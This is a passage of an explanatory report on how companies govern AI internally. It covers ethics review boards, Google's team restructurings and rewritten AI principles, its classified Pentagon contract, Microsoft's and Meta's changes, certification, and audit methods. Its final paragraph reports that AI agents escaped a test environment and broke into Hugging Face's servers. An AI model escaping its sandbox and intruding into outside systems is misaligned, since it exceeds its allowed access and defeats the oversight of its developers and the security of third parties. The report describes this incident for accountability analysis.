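Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organization. Their evidence shows only that people liked boards, since nobody could say what level of performance would count as success. The available measures are also easy to misread. If a board catches more problems, the reviewers could have improved or the products could have got worse. A bank with no public failures may have a good board, or it may have a discriminatory model that nobody has noticed.

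Practitioners elsewhere had mixed experiences of formal review. A few of Ali's interviewees worked at companies where compulsory impact assessments sent sensitive products to a committee for approval, and they mostly liked the system. People in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that a formal procedure gave them more leverage in negotiations. At one company the process was voluntary at first, with staff "banging on virtual doors," and became compulsory later with support from the company's leaders. But the scientist who heard that the findings didn't matter also worked under a formal procedure. A committee seems to help most when it can refuse a project and the company is used to accepting refusals.

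Ten of Hadley's 17 interviewees thought that responsible AI needed to fit into the organization's existing procedures, and six mentioned support from leaders. Thirteen named the conflict with profit as an obstacle. One interviewee saw how this conflict could threaten the reviewers' own jobs. Companies often judged responsible AI staff by measures designed for programmers, which didn't count the harms they prevented, so these staff scored badly and were among the first to lose their jobs.

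### Is there really a gap between principles and practice?

Researchers usually say that a company's products fall short of its principles, and that better tools or stronger incentives should close the gap. Ruster and Davis challenge this view in *The Gaps that Never Were* (2025), and Do-Ngoc and Carmel continue the argument in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026). They say that employees work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data and users, and that the answer changes how they understand the principle, so it has no fixed meaning for them to apply well or badly.

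Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who had worked on AI systems to combat human trafficking, in settings that included companies, law enforcement and research. The interviews don't directly concern corporate review teams, but the field is useful because nearly everyone in it shares a moral purpose, so indifference can't explain their disagreements.

Practitioners could sincerely claim to respect privacy while meaning very different things by it. One team built a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot had no user accounts, had a button for leaving quickly, and reset after two hours without activity. An investigator who searched the dark web for traffickers thought of privacy mainly as a duty to protect the data they had already collected.

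The researchers identify four points at which an ethical concern can go unaddressed. People may fail to notice it, notice it but decide that something else matters more, lack the power or money to act on it, or build a safeguard that is too narrow or doesn't last. One investigator, when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry." A researcher saw the need to spend time with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labor but had no budget to do so.

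This distinction matters because each failure needs a different remedy. Training may help someone who hasn't noticed a problem, but it would not have helped the Bard reviewers, who had already noticed the risks. Much of the corporate research is about people in their position.

Some employees do not notice risks in the first place, and giving reviewers a veto would not change that. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers worked with a technology organization that wanted to introduce responsible AI procedures everywhere. They sat in on 11 meetings and four working sessions in 2023 and interviewed two supporters of the procedures and three data scientists. They had planned to improve the organization's checklists and templates, but found that the more pressing problem was employees who resisted using them or saw no connection with their own work.

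Google's work on "internationally accepted norms" supports this view, but the argument can be too generous to companies, because a company can never break a principle that means whatever its employees work out in practice. Outsiders need something fixed to compare a company's conduct with, and most of them have only the published text. It makes sense to keep the idea of a gap between principles and practice for clear promises, such as a ban on a type of product, and to use Do-Ngoc and Carmel's approach for words like "fair" and "beneficial."

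### Who is missing from the interviews

| Study | Interviews | When | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | 2020 or earlier | People with responsible AI projects in industry |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | About 2022 | Mostly AI ethics workers, and four others in machine learning |
| *Minimum Viable Ethics* | 26 | February–July 2023 | AI ethics workers at eight companies |
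| Hadley and colleagues | 17 | July–September 2023 | Technical staff in companies and other organizations |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | July–September 2023 | Mostly scientists and engineers, at 13 companies |

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts, online ethics groups and earlier interviewees' recommendations, often in the same few months. The profession is small, so some people may have taken part in more than one study. All the participants volunteered, and most already believed in the work.

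Few of the product managers who negotiate with reviewers took part. *Minimum Viable Ethics* includes ten product or project managers, but the researchers recruited them because they worked on AI ethics. Product managers who overruled a reviewer might say, in some cases correctly, that the warning was vague, that the fix would have hurt other users, or that the reviewer misunderstood the product.

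Anonymity let people speak honestly, but it also prevents anyone from checking what they said. A reader can't compare a complaint about a company with that company's published procedures, or tell whether several complaints are about the same employer. The interviews are also getting old. Three of the studies date from 2023, before Microsoft rebuilt its rules and companies had to review large numbers of AI agents.

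None of the five studies measured whether ethics work prevented harm. That would require comparing similar products with and without a review, which companies rarely allow. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. *Minimum Viable Ethics* suggests a simpler measure, which is how often managers approve a software update that pushes a fairness score past the agreed limit. A company could count this from its own records.

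## Why have these teams been reorganised, and what replaced them?

Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, ten months after it released Bard against the advice of two reviewers. It has since rewritten the AI Principles that the team applied and described a new set of forums for reviewing launches. Microsoft and Meta have also closed or dispersed teams that worked on responsible AI. Companies usually say that specialists do more good when they work closer to the products or to each other, but the specialists often worry that these changes will make it harder for them to object.

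### Google's reviewers change departments twice

The AI Principles reviewers joined Google's Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022. They now worked beside staff who enforced company rules and were also used to refusing colleagues' requests. The move fit Google's plan, under way in 2023, to bring AI reviews into enterprise risk management.

This arrangement lasted less than two years. In January 2024 Jen Gennai, the team's founder, suddenly left her role, and Google transferred 90% of the team to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, a summary of press coverage. Google said the move brought the team to the center of its trust and safety work and the work would continue. It gave few details about how reviews would run, and some employees questioned whether the company could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

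Google's reason is plausible because trust and safety staff see every day how people abuse products, and reviewers need that knowledge to judge which misuse is likely. The two groups also already had a connection, since Gennai had led user research in trust and safety before she founded the team, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. But trust and safety staff also build filters and enforce rules, and a reviewer may find it awkward to reject a safeguard that a colleague in the same department designed.

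Google's Trust and Safety department was under strain when the AI Principles reviewers arrived. In March 2024 Google cut jobs there while the remaining staff dealt with complaints that Gemini, its main AI model, had generated historically inaccurate pictures of people. ITPro Today's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* quoted a source who called the workload overwhelming. Google said it had long planned the cuts, which did not affect the people who worked directly on Gemini. It is not clear whether any former AI Principles reviewers lost their jobs.

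Trust and safety belonged to the global affairs division under Kent Walker, who had told the ATRC to fast-track AI projects after ChatGPT's release. The reviewers may already have worked under him, since the compliance office may also have reported to him.

### The research team's separate history

Google's best-known dispute over AI ethics involved researchers, not AI Principles reviewers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google Research. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential documents outside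 the company.

That month, Google put its responsible AI research under one executive, Marian Croak, to stabilize the groups involved (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). In April, Samy Bengio, a manager whom the Ethical AI researchers regarded as an ally, resigned. Google pointed out that hundreds of people there still worked on responsible AI and had published more than 200 papers in a year (BloombergQuint, *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*). These figures don't bear on Gebru's dispute, which was about a paper that managers did not want to publish under Google's name.

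In April 2024 Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google's responsible AI researchers would also move, joining Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." He added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety and that Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features. He expected these changes to clarify who was responsible for what.

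In the summer of 2026 Google again decided to move some of this work away from the models. It planned to transfer about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). These employees tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some feared they would lose access to Gemini's developers and so wouldn't know which questions to investigate. A few asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

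| When | Who moved | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI Principles reviewers | Office of Compliance and Integrity |
| January 2024 | 90% of the AI Principles reviewers | Trust and safety, in global affairs |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI researchers | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 (planned) | About 90 AI responsibility staff at DeepMind | Global affairs |

In 2026, Google said that bringing its responsibility teams "closer together" would help them make models and products safer. In 2024, it had wanted the researchers closer to the models. Each reason makes sense on its own, but moving people closer to one group usually moves them further from another. Google did not explain why its priorities had changed, or how many of the 90 had been part of the 2024 transfer.

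Competition may have played a part. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, several top researchers had left for rival companies, and Google was changing DeepMind's leadership. Such problems give a company good reasons to simplify its research lab, but they don't prove that Google moved the team in order to launch faster.

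### What happens to a review when its standard changes

Reviewers get some of their authority from the company's published principles. If a project breaks a clear promise, a reviewer only has to point to that promise, and an executive who wants to proceed has to justify breaking it. Once the company deletes the promise, the reviewer can still object, but has to persuade people that the project itself is a bad idea.

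In February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives and four prohibited areas in its AI principles with three broad principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The Next Web noted that the company cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership." James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the change, also argued that democracies should lead AI development.

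| Question for a reviewer | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Can Google build something whose main purpose is to injure people? | No | No specific rule; the reviewer has to weigh benefits and risks |
| Can it build surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms? | No | No rule on surveillance; the reviewer can appeal to human rights |
| Can it build something whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights? | No | Google promises oversight that aligns its work with both, but names no forbidden purposes |
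| Can it launch a risky product with large benefits? | Yes, if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Yes, on much the same test |
| Does it have to guard against unfair bias? | Yes | Yes |

Most reviews raise questions like the last two, so the new text probably changed little for someone assessing a photo app. It made much more difference to reviews that raise the first three. A product team gains nothing by claiming larger benefits under a ban, because the reviewer does not weigh them. Under a balancing test, the team can argue that a targeting system will save soldiers' lives, and the reviewer needs some way to compare those lives with the ones the system might take.

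The change also affects precedents. Google's reviewers had spent years turning the phrase "internationally accepted norms" into four conditions, including necessity and proportionality, but the principles no longer contain that phrase. The conditions come from human rights practice, so reviewers can still apply them, but a product team can now ask why it should accept them. A salesperson could similarly ask Google Cloud to reconsider its 2018 refusal to sell general-purpose facial recognition. By contrast, the text-to-speech policy is mostly about impersonation and consent, so its reasoning still applies under the rewritten principles.

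The 2018 weapons ban that Google gave up did not clearly cover even Project Maven, the contract that employees had protested against. A ban also makes it hard to approve weapons that many people would consider beneficial, such as a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a city. Under the 2025 text, reviewers can still refuse a weapon if they think the risks are too great, but they have to win that argument each time, often against more senior people who have a customer waiting.

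### The classified Pentagon contract

Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is a good test of the new text because it bears on the deleted pledges about weapons and surveillance. The Information, citing an unnamed source, reported that the agreement lets the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." Uses of such networks include mission planning and weapons targeting. Reuters could not verify the terms, according to its article in The Jerusalem Post. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" wording.

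Three of the reported terms matter most here:

- both sides state that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly oversee and control;
- Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions;
- Google has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

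Google defended the agreement as a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was offering access to its commercial models on standard terms, and that its work for the government covered areas such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity. The Pentagon does not want private companies to have the final say over how it uses their products. There is a serious argument for that position, since voters can remove a government but not Google's executives. When Anthropic turned down similar terms, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk and told defense contractors to stop using its products.

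More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to reject all classified work. They feared uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but mainly objected that these could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them." The Next Web reported that the early signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Some worked at DeepMind, which builds Gemini, and others at Google Cloud, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

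The surveillance framework that Google's reviewers developed before the rewrite gives their objection some support. Reviewers using it looked for ways to prevent misuse, reduce the remaining harm, and track what customers did. The Pentagon contract has wording about misuse, but experts told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that it places no enforceable obligation on the government. Filters could reduce harm, but the government can ask Google to change them. Tracking is the hardest part, because Google cannot see the questions or answers on a network cut off from the internet. Reviewers often approve a product on conditions, but here nobody at Google could check whether the customer was meeting them.

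OpenAI's earlier agreement seems to have left the company more control. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, also appeared to include a guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

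The 2018 principles might not have blocked the deal. Gemini's main purpose is not to injure anyone, so an executive could have argued that selling access to it was different from building a weapon. Google had dropped out of the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, so it apparently still makes that kind of distinction.

The old surveillance pledge would have been more useful to a reviewer. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy people's data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance in practice. Such a program could count as a "lawful government purpose." Under the 2018 text, a reviewer could also have asked whether the program was necessary and proportionate and, if it was not, pointed to Google's public promise not to support it.

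Google did not change course. Its leaders told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the military. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that the letter had about a thousand signatures, but that many colleagues had never heard of the contract because Google had not clearly told them about it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Turner (2026) explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he resigned after seeing that Google's restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's. None of these accounts shows whether anyone reviewed the contract against the AI Principles.

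### Google's review forums in 2026

Google's February 2026 progress report describes separate reviews for models and for the applications that use them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models such as Gemini. Applications go through the company's launch infrastructure and "centralized expert risk reviews," and some also go to forums that specialize in applications. The AGI Futures Council gives long-term advice and does not approve products.

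The division between models and applications reflects how Google now builds AI. In 2018 a team might train a model for a single product, so one review could cover both. Today a single version of Gemini can be used in dozens of products. Reviewers can test the model once for dangers that would arise in any product, such as help with cyberattacks, and leave questions about children or medical advice to the review of each application.

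For the most severe dangers, Google uses its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. One recent threshold covers the ability to manipulate people systematically in conversation. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google tested it against these thresholds, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, and obtained assessments from outside companies including Apollo Research. It then published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to release. Reviewers in 2022 had no comparable thresholds for Parti or Imagen.

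A capability threshold covers less than a principle does. Reviewers can use it to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not whether Google should sell an ordinary model to a particular police force.

| Before 2024 | What Google describes in 2026 |
|---|---|
| First assessments by the Responsible Innovation team | Central expert risk reviews; Google does not say who conducts them |
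| ATRC decisions on the hardest cases | The Launch Review forum for models; no named successor for other difficult cases |
| Google Cloud's product committee | Possibly one of the application forums, which Google does not name |
| Google Cloud's committee on custom deals | None named |
| ProFair fairness tests | Broader testing teams; one of them completed more than 350 red-team exercises in 2025 |
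| Reviews of ideas and research papers on request | None named; Google describes only reviews of launches |
| A library of precedents | None named |

A function without a named successor may still exist. For example, Google held an ethics review before it left the drone-swarm contest, which suggests that somebody still examines some deals. Several of the 16 pages in Google's report describe the benefits of the company's AI. The report predates the leadership changes at DeepMind and the September transfer, so parts of it may be out of date.

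The new system probably covers more products than the old one, which was mostly voluntary. Reviews are now part of the launch infrastructure, so they should be much harder to skip by accident.

However, a review system organized around launches can miss decisions that don't involve one. The Pentagon contract amended an existing agreement to give the Pentagon access to an existing model on a new network, so there may have been no launch to trigger a review. Cloud's old deal committee might also have missed the contract, because it examined only custom work, but its members were at least responsible for asking who the customer was.

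### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020. They helped designers and engineers turn the company's principles into features, while the Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules. A reorganization in October 2022 left the team with about seven people, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023 as part of a much larger round of job cuts, the newsletter Platformer reported at the time. In a recording Platformer heard, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

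Microsoft confirmed the cut but said it had been adding responsible AI staff in its product groups and in the Office for six years. The Office survived, and its reviews have grown a great deal since. But Microsoft lost a group who could show an engineer what a rule meant for a particular screen or button. Its Champs now do some of that work, often alongside another job.

Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group that builds generative AI products and others moved to AI infrastructure, according to The Information. Meta confirmed the change and said the staff would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. In terms of the three lines model, Meta moved specialists from the second line to the first. They could now influence a product from the beginning, but they reported to managers who wanted to release it.

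In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. These reviews cover privacy and harm to users on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so they are broader than a check against AI principles. Under the plan, a product team fills out a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, along with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

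Even accurate software could miss a fair number of risky products at that scale. As an invented example, suppose a company reviews 10,000 changes a year and automates 9,000 of those reviews, and the software wrongly clears 1% of the changes it handles. Ninety risky changes would then reach users without human review. People reviewing all 10,000 would also make mistakes, perhaps more of them. Which method misses more depends on error rates that Meta has not published.

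Microsoft also sorts its generative AI cases with software, but specialists still handle the sensitive ones. Under Meta's plan, as NPR described it, software makes the decision in most cases. An overly optimistic answer from a product team could cause an error in either system, although at Microsoft a person is more likely to notice it afterward.

### Integration against independence

Reviewers complain that they hear about products too late. Integration solves this because a reviewer who works beside the engineers can object before anyone has collected the data.

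Google's reviewers had less independence before the 2024 split than the reaction to it might suggest. When Google released Bard, they worked in the compliance office, separate from the product teams, and still could not stop the release. They had different managers from the product teams, but no veto or protected way to tell the board that they disagreed.

DeepMind's history is a stronger argument for keeping some distance. When Google bought the lab in 2014, its leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to Time. The lab was largely independent of Google's headquarters for years, but its leaders tried and failed to gain more autonomy in 2021, and Google merged it with its other main AI group in 2023. In 2024 DeepMind employees circulated a letter objecting to military contracts, and three months later they had received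 "no meaningful response from leadership." Two years after that, Google agreed to put Gemini on classified networks. The promise might not have held even without the merger, but DeepMind would have been better placed to refuse as a separate lab.

Integration therefore seems safest when a company keeps a separate group that can still say no. Microsoft kept such a group, its Office of Responsible AI, while Meta's 2023 change left it without a comparable central team. Google is somewhere in between, because it describes central expert reviews but not who the reviewers are or whom they report to.

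Putting Google's responsibility staff in global affairs adds a conflict. The division's lobbyists and policy staff need to reassure governments about Google's products, while the people testing Gemini for biological risks may find something alarming. If that happens while the lobbyists are telling lawmakers that the model is safe, the same executive may have to decide which group to support.

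## How can anyone outside the company tell whether the reviews work?

Google says that experts review its AI launches, but it does not say who they are, so outsiders largely have to trust that the experts do good work. Companies offer evidence such as annual reports, certificates and audits, but most of it concerns whether a company has a review procedure. It is much harder to find out whether the reviewers made good decisions.

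### The ethics-washing charge

Ethics washing means using ethics statements or teams for appearance without changing what the company does. Timnit Gebru, who had led AI ethics research at Google, told VentureBeat that skepticism was "very much warranted" for anything about ethics from corporations, because it "serves as PR." She thought companies could too easily point to an independent ethics team as proof that they cared and then not act on its work.

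A company writes the principles its AI assurance team applies, hires the reviewers, can overrule them, and picks the cases it describes in public. If the principles become inconvenient, it can rewrite them, as Google did in 2025, and it can break up the team, as Google did in 2024. The company has this control even if the reviewers are capable and believe in their work, and their sincerity makes the team more convincing to regulators and customers. A company whose reviews changed nothing could publish much the same reports as one whose reviews prevented serious harm. As long as outsiders can't tell the two apart, they have little reason to give either company credit for its reviews.

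The known refusals are only a partial answer, because company officials chose to reveal most of them. Gebru doubted that ethical AI work was possible inside industry without strong labor and whistleblower protection laws. Margaret Mitchell, her former co-lead, still thought it was possible there, where profit is one value to weigh among others.

### The case for private reviews

Companies can reply that reviews work better in private. A reviewer will write "this product could hurt people" more readily in an internal file than in one that journalists and opposing lawyers will read. Engineers are also more willing to show reviewers a half-finished model if its faults won't appear in the news. Publishing reviews could also reveal unreleased products to competitors or explain how a model could help someone build a weapon. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023)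 makes the related point that whistleblowers may need a trusted contact inside the company when spreading their information could do harm.

This is a good argument for keeping individual files closed, at least until the product is on sale. It is a much weaker argument against publishing totals, because the number of products that reviewers refused last year reveals no trade secret. Privacy also protects reviewers only from outsiders, and they may be most afraid of their own managers. A company can also let an auditor read its files under a confidentiality agreement.

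### Annual reports and the OECD's questions

Annual reports are useful mainly because they commit a company to statements that others can check against events. When Google wrote that it reviewed all its generative AI projects in 2023, for example, readers could compare that claim with what its employees had told reporters. But readers can't see what a company left out, such as the refusals missing from Microsoft's detailed examples.

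The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, hosts a reporting framework that reduces this problem a little. Companies that take part answer the same questions about how they manage AI risks, so readers can compare the companies and notice evasive answers, although the companies write the answers themselves.

The answers Microsoft published in April 2025 vary a lot in usefulness. The company replied only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. It said much more about the limits of its risk measurements, conceding that scientifically valid ways to evaluate generative AI were "nascent" and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. This tells an outsider not to put too much weight on a good test score. Microsoft also wrote that it would pause work on a highly capable model if it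 found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. To judge that promise, an outsider would need to know how often Microsoft had found such a risk and what it did next.

### What a certificate covers

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace. This international standard for managing AI requires an organization to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. Outside certifiers check whether these arrangements exist and whether staff follow them, but the organization decides how much risk it will accept.

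Google also reported that Coalfire, an outside assessment firm, had rated its Cloud AI "mature." Coalfire evaluated Google Cloud's readiness under ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A rating like this can give a business customer some confidence that the supplier is organized, but the customer can't judge from it whether a particular product should have launched.

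A company can follow its review procedure every time and still make wrong decisions. Suppose a company reviews 500 products in a year (all the numbers in this example are invented). A certifier picks 50 of the files, finds a risk assessment, a list of conditions and a signature in every one, and concludes that the company is following its procedure. A second examiner could test the same 50 products again and conclude, without contradicting the certifier, that the reviewers should have refused ten of them.

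The second examination is harder. Reasonable people disagree about what is "socially beneficial," so some of the ten may be differences of opinion. Examiners can partly deal with this by counting clear errors, such as a harm the reviewers overlooked that a simple test would have found. They also have to choose the files at random, because a company could steer them toward its best work. Even then, a clean result leaves some doubt, because if 20 of the 500 decisions were wrong, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 12% of the time.

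Certification is still useful, because a company without a procedure can hardly treat similar products alike, and repeat visits make it harder to drop the procedure quietly. But it might not have revealed the problem with Bard. An examiner might have found nothing wrong after checking only that reviewers had evaluated the chatbot and that senior leaders had approved it.

### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

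The best-documented outside look at a company's AI governance is *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit in late 2021. They sat in on internal meetings and meetings with the auditors, read working documents, and interviewed 18 people.

AstraZeneca published its principles for data and AI in November 2020. They cover privacy and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and human control and social benefit. The company then wrote a playbook for developers, procedures for a board that reviewed high-risk uses, and a document that broke the principles down into more specific commitments. The audit tested how far employees had adopted these in their everyday work.

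The company's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and a professional services firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi could not name the firm because of a confidentiality agreement. The auditors assessed the company's overall structure and then examined selected projects in depth, by interviewing decision-makers and reading sample documents. They did not inspect the code, data or output of any AI system. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

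The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. One of them said the richest information came from listening to the answers and following up. Open questions make it harder for staff to treat the audit as a formality, but two auditors may ask different questions and reach different conclusions.

Agreeing on what to audit was surprisingly hard. One manager objected that his group was "not doing any AI projects," only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical techniques. AstraZeneca responded with examples of what its rules covered, such as an automated test that sorted patients into different groups of a clinical trial, and what they didn't, such as a routine statistical test. But the examples didn't show which projects existed, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for the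 in-depth reviews. This is a serious weakness, because a department could leave out its most troublesome project, perhaps without meaning to, and the auditors wouldn't know it existed.

AstraZeneca's size caused other difficulties. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts, so "high risk" could mean different things in different offices. Some groups still did not know about the document of commitments during the audit. The auditors also could not see how suppliers had trained the systems that the company bought. When they asked about the training data for one system, an employee answered, "I don't know to be honest," and said he had tried and failed to get access.

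The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, even though Mökander and Floridi considered it fairly light. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that developers of the most advanced models put out a major release about every 110 days. A 14-week (98-day) audit that began at one release would end only about 12 days before the next.

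The approaching audit made managers discuss the principles with their teams and gave departments a reason to set up their own procedures. Some of that may have been for show, and one interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure whether results improved afterward for the people affected by the company's AI systems. They concluded that an audit of this type can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but not the effects a self-learning system will have over time.

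AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through a university studentship, which he disclosed as a possible source of bias. The audit was for the company's own decision-makers, so the public knows more about how the auditors worked than about what they concluded.

### Auditing the product itself

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and eight Google employees, including Gebru and Mitchell, describes an audit procedure that does test products. A company's own staff carry out the procedure, called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and her coauthors illustrate it with an imaginary company that builds a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

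| Stage | What the auditors do | The photo booth |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Confirm the product's purpose and the principles that apply, look at similar products, and ask whom it could affect | The worst likely harm is that some customers feel excluded |
| Mapping | Record who built what, interview them, and start a list of possible failures | The camera may not respond to some people with autism, or to people who smile less in formal photos |
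| Artifact collection | Gather documents about the data and the model, and get missing ones written | About 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | The software works less well for some underrepresented groups, and images of faces raise a privacy risk |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles, agree on fixes with the engineers, and write the final report | The engineers use more varied training data and leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on |

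The list of failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers use for aircraft and medical devices. They go through a design, ask how it could fail and what would happen if it did, and test the most important risks first. The photo booth passes once the engineers make the changes. A second imaginary client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The company might have to cancel that project.

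This procedure goes further than AstraZeneca's audit because the auditors find out how the product behaves. They also put their documents into a design history file, modeled on the one US law requires medical device makers to keep. Somebody can use it later to reconstruct who made each decision and what they knew. For Bard, such a file would have preserved the two reviewers' recommendation alongside their director's changes.

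The procedure leaves some hard questions open, including which products to audit and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Raji and her coauthors also admit that internal auditors share an interest with the company they are auditing. Outside auditors don't share that interest, but they can often only send questions to a finished product and look at the answers, because the company keeps its training data secret. The two groups can help each other if the company lets the outside auditors read the internal auditors' file.

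### Auditors who report to the board

Schuett wants the developers of the most advanced AI to have internal audit in the strict corporate sense, as the third of the three lines. Outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the assessment it gets from the chief risk officer of how large the risks are.

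Such auditors could check whether a developer's safety tests measure what they should, and whether the developer keeps its promises to pause work when its safeguards are inadequate. A pause is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings where staff decide whether they are. Employees could also bring concerns to the auditors without going through their own managers. Schuett mentions that auditors could examine how well a company follows its ethics principles, which would amount to checking the assurance team.

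In a 2024 revision of the paper, Schuett found no public sign that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had an internal audit function, though Google as a whole seems to have one. He acknowledges that auditors would slow releases, that executives often influence auditors informally, and that few people know both auditing and AI. But a delay can also benefit the company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

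Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's governance. Governance auditors look at who can approve a release, how disagreements reach senior people, and who can override a decision. These audits cost the least, cause little delay, and stay valid longest because companies change their governance rules less often than their models. They seem a good fit for AI Principles reviews because the dispute over Bard was about these same governance questions. But a governance audit would not have established whether Bard was safe enough to release.

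Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks. They also have to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessment. The public benefits only indirectly, because outsiders usually can't read the results.

### Outside experts who depend on the company

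In 2019, Google set up an outside council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and dissolved it within ten days. Its members included the chief executive of a military drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. According to TechRadar, employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published a letter opposing James, whom they accused of hostility to LGBT people, and one council member resigned. The argument was about who belonged on the council, which had hardly had time to review anything. Google had chosen the members and could dismiss them all when they became a problem.

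A more recent dispute at OpenAI concerns employees who deal with outside experts. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

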